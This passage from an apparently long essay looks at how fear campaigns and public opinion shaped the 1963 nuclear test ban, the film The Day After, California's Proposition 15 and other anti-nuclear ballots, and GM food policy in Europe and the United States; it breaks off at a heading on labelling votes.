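The treaty still needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Kennedy set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, with Cousins as its main organiser, and on 7 August he told the organisers that their job would be tough and that they had his total support, according to Common Dreams (2013). Cousins planned the campaign in partnership with Kennedy, White House officials and congressional leaders, and debated the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of the treaty, on television.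 Wittner describes much of Cousins's work as taking place behind the scenes and gives no figure for advertising, so the result is not a good test of what paid media can do.

The committee started with majority support for the treaty. Harris had found 73% in favour in July, and Graham places support after the initialling somewhere between 60% and over 80%. Common Dreams reports that 80% of the public opposed the treaty in August, which would make the campaign one of the most successful ever run, but that figure is almost certainly wrong. The committee also had a better message than SANE's, because its members were now promoting an agreement that bound the Soviet Union too. Graham attributes the change in message more to luck than to any study of the polls.

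On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Approves Test Ban*, 1963). That was 14 votes more than it needed. In May, a private count had put a comprehensive ban, which would also have covered underground tests, ten votes short. Graham thinks the published polls made the difference, because senators who usually opposed Kennedy on defence saw nothing to gain from a fight. Kennedy also won over Eisenhower and the military chiefs, who received promises of more underground testing and a standing capacity to resume atmospheric tests.

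Public opinion therefore mattered most at ratification and explains much less about why there was a treaty to ratify. The Soviet Union had rejected a limited ban in 1961, and in 1962 the United States offered a draft close to the final text without getting an agreement. American fears about fallout in milk can't account for Khrushchev's acceptance a year later. I. F. Stone, in The New York Review of Books, described the treaty as part of the thaw after the missile crisis, in a cycle of hostility and thaw between the two governments. Graham agrees that the crisis was the final impetus for the treaty. Kennedy had decided to pursue a limited ban before he knew how popular a treaty would be, which he learned partly from the cheering at his speeches.

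The fallout advertisements probably contributed to the test ban indirectly. They built an organisation, and leading it added to the standing of a man who could talk to both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Few sponsors of a fear campaign could plan on a similar connection.

### After the fallout stopped

The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. It addressed fallout, the danger featured in the advertisements, but did not stop the arms race. Boyer reports that in 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, although both superpowers were still building and testing weapons. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

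Better relations with Moscow would have lowered anxiety in any case. But SANE had presented a test ban as the first step towards disarmament, and most of the public sought no further steps after it. A campaign that makes a vast danger tangible by focusing on one part of it may lose its audience once a law deals with that part.

Nuclear fear still had some use in elections. Doyle Dane Bernbach, the agency behind the Spock advertisement, also made "Daisy", which Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign paid to broadcast once, on 7 September 1964. A small girl counts the petals she pulls from a flower, a man's voice takes over with a countdown, and a nuclear explosion fills the screen. The commercial urges viewers to vote for Johnson without promoting any law or naming his opponent, Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the test ban. News programmes replayed it, so it reached far more people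 than the paid broadcast alone. Johnson won by a landslide, but he had already been far ahead in the polls, and there is no reliable estimate of how many votes the commercial changed.

### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri during a nuclear war. More than 80 million Americans watched. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) puts the figure above 100 million and notes that the last hour ran without commercial breaks. ABC, a commercial broadcaster, chose to make the film, and no advocacy group bought the airtime or wrote the message. According to GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023), the film-makers turned down the Defense Department's help because officials wanted the script to show that the Soviets had attacked first.

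"The Day After" is still the closest precedent for a message about the end of civilisation. A large part of the country saw the same frightening film on the same night, about a catastrophe that had not happened and that no viewer could prevent alone. Researchers also knew the broadcast date in advance, so they could question people before and after.

Officials had disagreed about the effect of an earlier film, *On the Beach*, when it reached cinemas in 1959. In the film, the last survivors of a nuclear war await death in Australia. Eisenhower's civil defence director complained that it left people feeling utterly hopeless, while analysts at the State Department and the US Information Agency feared that its emotional appeal would lead audiences to demand radical disarmament.

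Research on *The Day After* suggests that both reactions can occur together. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. By then, nuclear war was more salient to them, they thought they were less likely to survive one, and fewer wanted to. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet more of them intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, and the increase was larger among those who had watched the film.

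This doesn't fully fit Witte's model. Steyaert (1985) used similar reasoning and began a study of 63 undergraduates expecting the film to make viewers less inclined to act, because it offered no clear remedy. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers lost confidence but still intended to act. However, they measured what people planned to do, and intentions that accompany falling confidence may not last long enough for people to write to Congress.

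Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the heavily publicised controversy around it, but they had no comparison group that had also missed the publicity, so other news that month could have had the same effect. The finding suggests that controversy over a campaign's frightening message may reach as many people as the message itself.

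Schofield and Pavelchak acknowledge, however, that polls about government policy had given the impression of little impact. For *Before and After The Day After* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some people before it and others after. Many observers had expected a large shift in attitudes, and the researchers called their results unexpected. Surveys a few hours apart leave almost no time for other events to interfere, but they miss any effect the advance publicity had already had, and any change of mind after people talked the film over at work.

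The film's content helps explain the gap. Supporters of a freeze on new weapons could take it as proof that the arms race was madness, and supporters of a military build-up could take it as a reason to deter the Soviets more firmly. Both groups already believed that nuclear war would be terrible. The film also didn't start a new wave of alarm. Powell's University of Chicago thesis cites surveys in which the feeling that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time of the broadcast.

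Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, nevertheless describe *The Day After* as a success that changed both opinion and policy. They add that its audience remembered Hiroshima, and that there is no comparable memory for warnings about AI extinction to evoke. The study they cite is evidence that the film made nuclear war more salient, but not that it changed policy.

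The case that the film affected policy depends mainly on President Reagan, who saw it before the public did, against his chief of staff's objections. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film was among the events of that autumn that led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. The Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow happened in the same months, so the film's own effect is impossible to isolate. If Craig is right, the film influenced policy without first changing the public's mind about it.

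## Nuclear power at the ballot box

The test-ban campaigners of 1963 needed a president and two-thirds of the Senate, but opponents of nuclear power stations could go straight to the voters in states that allow ballot initiatives. On 8 June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which supporters called the Nuclear Safeguards Act and opponents called the Nuclear Shutdown Initiative. It lost by two to one. Yet California has not approved a new nuclear plant since, because its legislature had passed a milder alternative that took effect when the measure failed.

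This was not a simple case of a paid fear campaign, because the state printed both sides' arguments in a free voters' pamphlet. The nuclear industry also issued frightening warnings and spent heavily to defeat the measure.

### What Proposition 15 would have required

Federal law capped the damages payable after a nuclear accident at $560 million. According to the California Secretary of State's *California Voters Pamphlet* (1976), Proposition 15 would have cut the state's nuclear plants to 60% of their licensed power by June 1977 unless Congress removed the cap or the operators waived it.

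The measure also set a safety test. By June 1979, two-thirds of each house of the legislature had to find it reasonable to expect that, within the next two years, full testing would show the plants' safety systems worked and that radioactive waste could be stored with no reasonable chance of a harmful leak. Without that finding, nobody could build a new plant, and existing ones would have to run at 60%. If the legislature had not confirmed both points by June 1981, output would fall by a further 10% a year until the plants stopped.

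Supporters told voters that the measure would not close any plant, since only the legislature could do that. Opponents pointed out that the two-thirds rule would let 14 of the state's 120 legislators, just over a third of the Senate, block the finding. The measure would therefore have made closure the default.

### Who paid, and what they claimed

Nearly half a million Californians signed petitions to put the measure on the ballot. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth backed it, and three nuclear engineers who had resigned from General Electric brought it publicity that advertising could not have bought. *Nuclear Power*, a newspaper article from that spring, reported that opponents had raised $1.5 million by 3 May and that informed observers expected the total to grow much larger.

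Much of the opposition money came from companies with an interest in reactors, including the manufacturer Westinghouse and the engineering firm Bechtel. In his column *A Down-Home Review of Power*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who supported the measure, also listed General Motors, General Electric and the New York utility Consolidated Edison as contributors. Utilities elsewhere hoped that defeating the measure in California would discourage similar ones in their own states. A file from California's campaign regulator, the FPPC (1976), includes a letter in which a Minneapolis power company told its shareholders to vote no, while acknowledging that it generated no electricity in California.

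A state law would have restrained this spending. According to Justice Mosk's account in the California Supreme Court's opinion, each side was allowed at least $500,000 but no more than 8 cents per adult, or about $1.2 million in a state with some 15 million adults. The opponents' committee, Citizens for Jobs and Energy, challenged the limits, and the court struck them down in April. The federal government also helped the opponents. GAO's *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome* (1978), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, found that the federal energy research agency had stepped up its exhibits, publications and speeches in California before the vote. Senior officials meant to present nuclear power favourably and avoid discussing its drawbacks objectively, which no law prohibited.

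In the voters' pamphlet, supporters cited a government report released in 1973 that estimated a reactor accident could kill 45,000 people, injure 100,000 and cause $17 billion in damage. They said that all six scale-model tests of the emergency safety systems had failed. They also argued that the industry had failed for 30 years to find a safe way to store its waste.

Opponents replied that no member of the public had ever suffered an injury from a commercial nuclear plant. But they mostly warned about what would happen without nuclear power: a $2 billion bill, or $250 per family, along with dirtier air and more dependence on Middle Eastern oil. Less than three years after the Arab oil embargo, voters could easily imagine an energy shortage.

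The supporters' answer on cost was weak. They said the measure would cost each resident four cents, but that figure covered only an $800,000 advisory group. The state's analyst thought that closing every plant, including those under construction, could cause investment losses of up to $2.3 billion, though it was unclear whether customers, shareholders or taxpayers would pay.

*California's Proposition 15*, Pacific Gas and Electric's account of its own side's victory, credits the win to this emphasis on higher bills, lost jobs and worse alternatives, and describes the supporters' campaign as badly managed and inconsistent. The utility's view of its opponents deserves some scepticism, but there was a real tension in the supporters' message. Their official argument promised safety without a shutdown, while *Nuclear Power*, a pamphlet written for the same campaign by Brown, FitzGerald and colleagues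 (1976), aimed to slow the introduction of nuclear power.

### How voters decided

Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)* gives the result as 32.5% in favour and 67.5% against. About 70% of voters turned out, and 97% of those voted on the measure, so only a few of them found the issue too obscure or dull to vote on.

*Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979), a study for the research organisation RAND, surveyed a panel of more than 1,000 Californian adults in two stages. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, and how much they knew had almost no bearing on whether they liked them. People opposed nuclear power mainly because they held a consistent set of beliefs about its risks. The belief most closely tied to their overall view was that radioactive waste would harm future generations. This seems to have been more central to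 their unease than the more dramatic prospect of 45,000 deaths in one accident. But people who already disliked nuclear power may have been readier to believe the worst about its waste, so the survey can't show that this fear came first.

The final report from RAND found that two-thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development through 1978 and that people voted accordingly; almost exactly the same share voted no. The simplest reading is that the opponents' advertising reminded people why they favoured nuclear power, or at least kept the word "safeguards" from winning them over. There is no sign that the supporters' warnings changed the public's underlying view or provoked a lasting backlash in favour of reactors. Opposition money tends to reduce a measure's chances, as de Figueiredo and colleagues found for Californian initiatives from 1976 onwards, but most of the public was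 on the other side of this measure from the start.

Some votes may not have reflected voters' opinions of nuclear power. Shockley (1985), in *Direct Democracy, Campaign Finance, and the Courts*, notes that Hensler and Hensler found some confusion about whether a vote for nuclear safety meant more nuclear power or less.

The evidence on polarization is mixed. Hensler and Hensler found no strong link between attitudes to nuclear power and social background, and no sign that opposition was part of a wider ideology. But *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative*, another survey, found that people with conservative identifications and attitudes were generally more likely to oppose the measure. Both findings can be true if the link to ideology was modest. People with no fixed view of reactors might also have taken cues from their political side when voting on a particular law.

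### How a losing campaign produced a law

The petition gave the campaign leverage because, once enough people had signed it, the vote would take place on a fixed date, whatever legislators or utilities wanted. A committee of the state Assembly then studied the measure and possible alternatives and proposed a package of bills, which the legislature passed shortly before the vote.

The bills dropped the parts of Proposition 15 that threatened existing plants. They kept its demand about waste, the issue on which RAND later found public fear most closely tied to opposition. Under the bills, the state could not certify a new nuclear plant until the federal government had approved a demonstrated method for permanently disposing of high-level waste. They also required enough interim storage for each new plant's used fuel.

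Legislators also wrote the bills to take effect only if Proposition 15 failed. This gave voters who worried about waste but wanted to keep the existing reactors a reason to vote no. The measure failed, and the bills became law.

The link between the campaign and the law is unusually clear. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) describes the laws as an alternative to Proposition 15. But legislators acted before they knew how many people the advertisements had persuaded. They were responding to the chance, however small, of a much harsher law. Campaigners could not have made this threat in a place without citizen-initiated ballots.

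The utilities Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that Congress had given the federal government sole control of nuclear safety. The Supreme Court agreed about safety but upheld the ban on new plants, because California said its purpose was economic. Until there was a settled way to dispose of nuclear waste, nobody could estimate the cost of disposal, and reactors that ran out of storage space might have to shut. The state law let the federal government judge whether a disposal method was safe.

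The justices declined to investigate whether fear of radiation was the real motive. They said federal law would override a state ban based on safety, although two justices disagreed with that part of the reasoning. They also said a state clearly could not regulate how a plant operated.

Proposition 15 gave harm to Californians as the reason for its waste rules, and it would have cut the output of working reactors. Under the court's reasoning, much of it would probably have been invalid. The arguments that alarm voters most can be the wrong ones for defending a law in court. Had Proposition 15 passed, the milder laws would never have taken effect, and California might have ended up with less regulation than it got from the defeat.

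The ban did affect the industry's plans. A federal trial court found that it made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk", and that the utilities would revive their plans if the courts struck down the state's restrictions. The United States still has no permanent disposal site for this waste, so the ban has blocked new plants for half a century, even though its condition sounded like a delay.

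### The other states, and an exception in Missouri

In November 1976 voters in Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington rejected restrictions on nuclear power, in most cases by about two to one, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Unleashing Nuclear Power* (1976).

These results cast doubt on Pacific Gas and Electric's explanation that Californians found Proposition 15 too drastic. Oregon's measure was similar, with conditions on liability, testing and waste, according to Ballotpedia. But Washington's voters rejected a milder measure, which Ballotpedia describes as requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature, based on certain findings, before anyone built a new plant. Most people favoured nuclear power, whatever the details of a restriction.

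Nine states voted on anti-nuclear or public-power proposals in 1976, and *Battling for the referendum ballot* lists Missouri's as the only success. Voters there barred utilities from charging customers for power plants still under construction. They didn't have to settle an argument about reactor safety to pass a rule about electricity bills, yet the rule made reactors harder to finance because they took so long to build. One result is weak evidence that campaigning on money worked better than campaigning on fear, but it fits the way California's law survived.

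Montana voters rejected tighter conditions on nuclear facilities in 1976 but approved a 1978 measure that gave them the final say on new ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Nuclear issues on the ballot*. The first campaign may have made voters more receptive to the second measure, or they may simply have liked the idea of deciding for themselves.

### Austria rejects a finished plant

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up their first nuclear power station, already built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The government had promoted nuclear energy heavily, with support from industry and the trade unions. Voters rejected the plant by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. In December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity, and the plant never opened.

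Here the official campaign tried to reassure people. Its public debates were meant to inform them, but also gave opponents a platform and showed that experts disagreed. Citizens' groups with far less money could raise doubts about earthquakes, accidents and waste, and the vote was so close that they did not need to persuade many people.

Party politics could also have decided the result. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, supported the plant and hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave conservatives who favored nuclear power a reason to vote against the plant. Kreisky stayed, and six months later his party won a larger majority, so the vote was hardly a general rejection of his government. A swing of half a percentage point is too small to attribute to the opponents' warnings, the debates or Kreisky's hint. The vote does show that a public can reject a nuclear plant it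 has already paid for, even without a major accident to alarm it.

### Accidents and rising costs

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cannot explain California's law, Montana's vote or Austria's, because it happened later, in March 1979. Oregon voters, who had rejected restrictions in 1976, approved a measure in November 1980 that blocked new plants until a permanent waste site existed, and then required a public vote on each one. But two months earlier, voters in Maine had refused to close their state's only nuclear plant. The accident seems to have made people warier of new reactors without turning them against existing ones.

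Later disasters had clearer effects abroad. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine, and again in 2011, three months after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Germany shut eight reactors after Fukushima and closed its last three in 2023. Antinuclear movements had campaigned in both countries for years without winning a majority, and the accidents gave them one. Without those movements, though, governments might have reacted differently to the accidents.

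In the United States, costs had begun to stop the industry before any of these accidents. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco summarised research by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team under Irvin Bupp, which found that reactors ordered in 1965 took an average of 85 months to build and those ordered in 1969 took 115. The team expected a reactor ordered in 1974 to cost at least 50% more than the official estimate, and perhaps double it. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed 94 plants and cancelled 14.

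The bank thought the 1976 votes might help by reducing delays, and reported an industry forecast that nuclear power would supply half of US electricity by 1990. The actual share in 1990 was about a fifth. Although the industry won nearly all the 1976 ballots, utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Campaigns may have mattered partly by raising costs. The MIT team blamed much of the increase on procedural delays and design changes arising from the dispute over safety, and called the trend in costs "the economic result of a fundamental debate on nuclear power". Opponents who challenged plants at licensing hearings may have done more to stop reactors than the advertisements did. Wages, inflation and falling productivity on building sites also contributed to the increase in costs, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of opposition.

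### Safer plants or dirtier air

Defenders of the restrictions argue that public pressure forced a complacent industry to take safety seriously. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators demanded better operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. There is no good estimate of how many lives these rules saved, because their benefit is accidents that did not happen. The safety record doesn't help much, because opponents of Proposition 15 could already say in 1976, before these rules, that commercial reactors had never harmed the public. California's ban deserves little of the credit for any improvement because it only stopped new plants. The state had no power to change how existing ones ran.

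The opposing view is that fear of nuclear power left people breathing smoke from coal, oil and gas. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear plants prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009, assuming fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity. It estimated that nuclear power caused about 4,900 deaths.

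The best estimate of the cost of a particular restriction comes from Germany. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to show that mostly coal power and imports replaced the reactors that closed after Fukushima. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

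Germany had closed eight to ten reactors in the years studied, so 1,100 deaths a year is roughly 120 for each closed reactor. At that rate, closing a reactor would save lives overall only if it had a yearly chance of more than about 1 in 375 of an accident like the one in the Proposition 15 pamphlet, which would kill 45,000 people (45,000 ÷ 120 = 375). The world's reactors have run for some 20,000 reactor-years with two very large releases of radiation, and mainstream estimates put the deaths from both well below 45,000. On these numbers, closing working reactors while coal plants keep running is very hard to justify on health grounds.

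California's ban is easier to defend because it closed no plants and the state has relied much more on gas, which pollutes the air less than coal. The harm also depends on how many reactors the utilities would have finished. Pacific Gas and Electric once hoped for ten along the coast, according to *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026), an article for the Sierra Club, which still supports the ban. Most would probably have been cancelled, as many reactor orders elsewhere were. The ban has probably harmed health and increased carbon emissions, but by far less than the loss of ten working reactors would have.

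Governments have since moved back towards nuclear power, though with more promises than construction. *Does California Need New Nuclear Power Plants?* (Specht, 2025) lists plans to restart closed plants and an American pledge to triple nuclear capacity by 2050, but notes that only three conventional reactors had come online in the United States in two decades. Montana's legislature repealed the 1978 voter-approval law in 2021. In 2022 California's legislature voted to let Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, run until 2030, five years beyond its planned closure.

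California has been more reluctant to allow new reactors. A bill to repeal the 1976 ban died in committee in 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. In April 2026 an Assembly committee rejected an exemption for small reactors. A broader bill would have exempted modern designs, but after that vote its author cut it back to a study of what nuclear power could offer the state.

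## Genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered directly, usually so that they survive a weedkiller or resist insects. In the late 1990s, European governments stopped approving new GM crops. American farmers later planted them in most of their maize and soya fields, and American campaigners spent years trying to get food made from them labelled.

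Neither case is a straightforward paid fear campaign. In Europe, the frightening messages reached the public mostly through newspapers, at little cost to the campaigners, and the best-known advertiser was a biotechnology company trying to reassure people. In the United States, campaigners asked voters for a right to know what they were eating. The companies bought most of the advertising and warned of higher grocery bills, much as the opponents of Proposition 15 had warned of higher electricity bills.

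### Mad cow disease and unlabelled soya

British shoppers were not hostile to GM food at first. Durant and Lindsey (2000) note in *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’*, a study of media coverage for the UK Parliament, that cheese made with the help of modified yeast went on sale in the early 1990s and GM tomato paste followed in 1995–96. Both sold fairly well. In March 1996, the health minister announced that people had caught a new brain disease, probably by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The public had previously heard that BSE was no danger to humans.

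That autumn, ships began to bring in American soya that included a GM variety from Monsanto, a US chemical and seed company. The variety could survive Monsanto's weedkiller, Roundup. American farmers and processors had mixed it with ordinary soya because keeping the two apart would have cost more. Arthur (1998) reported in *It's hard to swallow* that soya went into about 60% of processed food. Shoppers had been able to avoid GM tomato paste, but they would now eat GM ingredients without knowing it. In Kim Witte's terms, the mixing made everyone feel susceptible and took away the easiest way of avoiding the threat.

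The new soya helped farmers control weeds but gave shoppers no obvious benefit. Gaskell argues in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* that people support a use of biotechnology only if they find it useful, and that they may see the risks as greater when they see no benefit. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which reports a survey from November 1999, found that Europeans increasingly opposed GM food but still supported medical uses of genetic engineering.

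Greenpeace protested against the first soya shipments, but few people noticed. Over the next two years environmental groups, consumer organisations and organic farmers formed a loose coalition. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and other activists pulled up test crops. In 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products, so worried shoppers could act without waiting for a law.

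### Monsanto's reassurance campaign

In the summer of 1998 Monsanto spent £1 million on newspaper advertisements in Britain. Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* had warned that such a campaign could plant fears people had never had. The advertisements were mostly text and had a tone of open debate. One, quoted by the campaigner Holder (1999) in *Selling a Revolution*, called food biotechnology "a matter of opinions" and said Monsanto believed readers should hear them all. The campaign also gave out Greenpeace's web address. Monbiot (1998) in *Counter Spun* called the campaign "a masterpiece of Machiavellian subterfuge".

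Monsanto was also tracking opinion through Stan Greenberg, a pollster who had worked for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair. That autumn someone leaked his findings to Greenpeace. According to BioWorld, the share of Britons who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998. FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives the starting figure as 35%. Greenberg told Monsanto that each time he thought opinion had reached its low point, it fell further.

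Critics presented this as proof that the advertisements had backfired. Arthur wrote that 44% of people opposed GM food before the campaign and 51% after it. But BioWorld gives 44% as the May 1998 result for a different question, about whether people had negative feelings towards the term "genetic modification". The share who did rose from 36% in October 1997 to 44% in May and 50% in September. That is about 1.1 points a month before the summer and 1.5 points a month during it, a difference too small for ordinary polls to measure.

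The industry had other setbacks that summer. The Prince of Wales called for a public debate on GM crops. English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, wanted a three-year moratorium, and a television documentary suggested that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The advertisements failed to stop the decline in public support, but there is no good evidence that they made it worse.

The advertisements may have worked on their intended audience. Monsanto had placed them in publications read by wealthier people, whom it expected to influence decision-makers, and Greenberg found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite". In his survey, 70% of MPs reacted positively to GM foods. By then, however, politicians were no longer the only people deciding the matter. Greenberg's team interviewed managers at six food retailers and found them angry that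 Monsanto had left them to win over the public. He described them as "very open to a moratorium", according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*.

One of his findings does look like a boomerang effect. Support for Monsanto's products fell when focus groups heard that British food safety agencies had approved its seed. After BSE, official approval reminded people of a system they no longer trusted.

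The campaign also drew complaints to Britain's advertising regulator. The Advertising Standards Authority's *Annual Report 1999* records 81 from members of the public, environmental groups and charities. The regulator decided that Monsanto was entitled to express its opinions but that some of its claims were misleading. In a statement that August, Monsanto (1999) said the regulator had upheld complaints on four points. Two concerned advertisements implying that Britain and more than 20 other countries had approved its GM potatoes and tomatoes. The third concerned a claim of 20 years of safety testing, when the company could document only 16. The fourth concerned accurate quotations from academics that hid experts' disagreement about whether genetic engineering was just an extension of traditional plant breeding.

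Monsanto apologised and noted that the regulator had rejected nine other points, including complaints about its environmental claims. The ruling came a year after the advertisements, too late to protect anyone they had misled, but it gave opponents an official finding against a company that had asked for the public's trust.

A campaign in Switzerland was better received. In June 1998 Swiss voters rejected a ban on genetic engineering by two to one. Holder, who opposed the industry, credits a coalition of scientists, patients, medical workers and farmers who talked about health, research and jobs while the companies stayed in the background. The coalition was also defending medical uses of genetic engineering, which Europeans liked more than any other use. In 2005, when the question was only about farming, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on GM crops.

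### The press storm and the moratorium

The researcher in the potato documentary was Arpad Pusztai. His institute had suspended him for announcing his results before other scientists had reviewed them. An environmental organisation arranged a letter of support from a group of scientists, which the Guardian published on 12 February 1999. GM food then led the national news for more than a week. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's house. That June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged Pusztai's study flawed and said it supported no conclusion about harm.

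Durant and Lindsey found that the divide in the coverage was between newspapers that campaigned on the issue and those that did not, rather than between popular and serious newspapers. The Express ran the headline "Mutant crops could kill you", and the more sober Guardian warned that birds could become extinct. The Daily Mail and the Express were competing for readers and tried to outdo each other. Science and technology reporters wrote no more than 15% of the news stories at any stage. In the weeks before the controversy broke out, a quarter of the articles on GM food mentioned BSE or a related term.

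The press coverage gave campaigners more publicity than they could have afforded to buy. But Durant and Lindsey doubt that editors would have campaigned without confidence that readers already agreed with them. In their account, public concern and press coverage reinforced each other. The opposition Conservatives demanded a moratorium, which Tony Blair's Labour government refused. Most food companies withdrew GM ingredients within months anyway.

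Several European countries began banning individual GM products in 1997, and the European Union approved no new ones after October 1998, though this moratorium was never a law. Governments explained their position in two statements in June 1999, reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Seven other countries said they would not authorise any GM product until it was shown to be harmless.

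The first five countries had enough votes to cause a deadlock. Approval required a weighted majority of the member states, so 26 of the 87 votes could block a decision, and these five held 30. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have pushed approvals through anyway, but it chose to avoid the conflict.

Both statements mention the need to restore public trust or confidence, which is unusually direct evidence that opinion influenced policy. But Britain, which had the intense press coverage, signed neither. British newspapers may have encouraged supermarkets and campaigners elsewhere, but they cannot be the main reason France or Greece suspended approvals.

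Ministers also agreed that month on a stricter approval law. According to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*, it would limit each approval to ten years and let authorities consider ethics as well as science. The freeze ended in 2004, after new labelling and tracing rules had passed. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to the WTO (2006), a panel ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay and that several countries' own bans lacked adequate risk assessments. By then the market had changed permanently, and EU farmers still grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, on a very small area.

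### How much of this was due to protest?

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has compared protests against several technologies, estimates that protest raised the chance of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six expert historians, far more work than he put into his other cases. For Germany's closure of its nuclear plants, he estimates a smaller effect of 10 to 30 points.

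Nobody can observe either probability. Even the first is a guess, because an event that happened was not necessarily certain to happen. An early version of Harrison's calculation treated the outcome as certain, which exaggerated the influence of protest, until a reader pointed out the mistake. The second requires imagining Europe with mad cow disease, unlabelled soya and competing tabloids but no Greenpeace. Harrison has taken part in protests about AI and says he tried to limit the effect on his judgement. His range is best read as an informed opinion that protest mattered a good deal.

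It also doesn't cover advertising. Harrison defines protest broadly enough to include lobbying supermarkets, which may have been the most effective part. Schurman argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the industry's structure was a primary reason the movement succeeded in Western Europe. The Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, similarly concludes that campaigners have more influence over a technology when buyers in its supply chain can pressure sellers. A supermarket that sells thousands of products can drop one ingredient to protect its reputation, whereas Monsanto depended on selling its seed. Harrison adds that the campaigners had allies in several countries' governments, such as Green parties.

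He also reports that between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food grew from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Both countries were among the five that suspended approvals.

### Three votes on labels

American regulators decided in 1992 that GM food needed no special label, so most Americans ate it without knowing. Campaigners proposed ballot measures to label the food rather than ban it, and in opinion polls about nine in ten Americans supported labeling.

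California voted on Proposition 37, a measure to label GM food, in November 2012. Organic food companies and alternative-health businesses paid for much of the campaign in favour. Monsanto, DuPont, PepsiCo and other seed and food companies paid for the campaign against it. Their advertisements claimed that the measure would add up to $400 a year to a family's grocery bill, invite frivolous lawsuits and create confusing rules. Soya milk would need a label, for example, but milk from cows fed GM soya would not. The advertisements said little about whether GM food was safe. In a poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times, support fell from 61% in September to 44% in October.

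Washington voted on Initiative 522 a year later. Opponents again warned of higher food prices and argued that so many products were exempt that the labels would mislead people. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group, collected $11 million from its members for the campaign and kept the companies' names out of public records. The state sued, and long after the vote a court fined the group $18 million. In Oregon, opponents of Measure 92 made the same arguments about cost and exemptions, and added that the measure would burden the state's farmers.

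| | California, 2012 | Washington, 2013 | Oregon, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls (for–against) | 61–25 in September, 44–42 in October | 66–21 in September, 46–42 in October | 49–44 in October |
| Spending in favour | about $9 million | about $8 million | $8–9 million |
| Spending against | about $46 million | about $22 million | about $21 million |
| Vote in favour | 48.6% | 48.9% | 49.97% |

Oregon's measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. In Colorado, which voted the same day, supporters raised less than $1 million and opponents raised about $16 million. Colorado's measure won about a third of the vote.

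The cost of labels was disputed because it depended on how food companies would respond. Printing a few more words on a packet is cheap, and a study for Consumers Union, which supported labels, put the cost at $2.30 per person a year. The $400 figure was based on the assumption that companies would replace GM ingredients with more expensive ones to avoid the label. That assumption had some basis, since European companies had done so, but it would hold only if Americans reacted to labels as Europeans had.

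### Why 90% support was not enough

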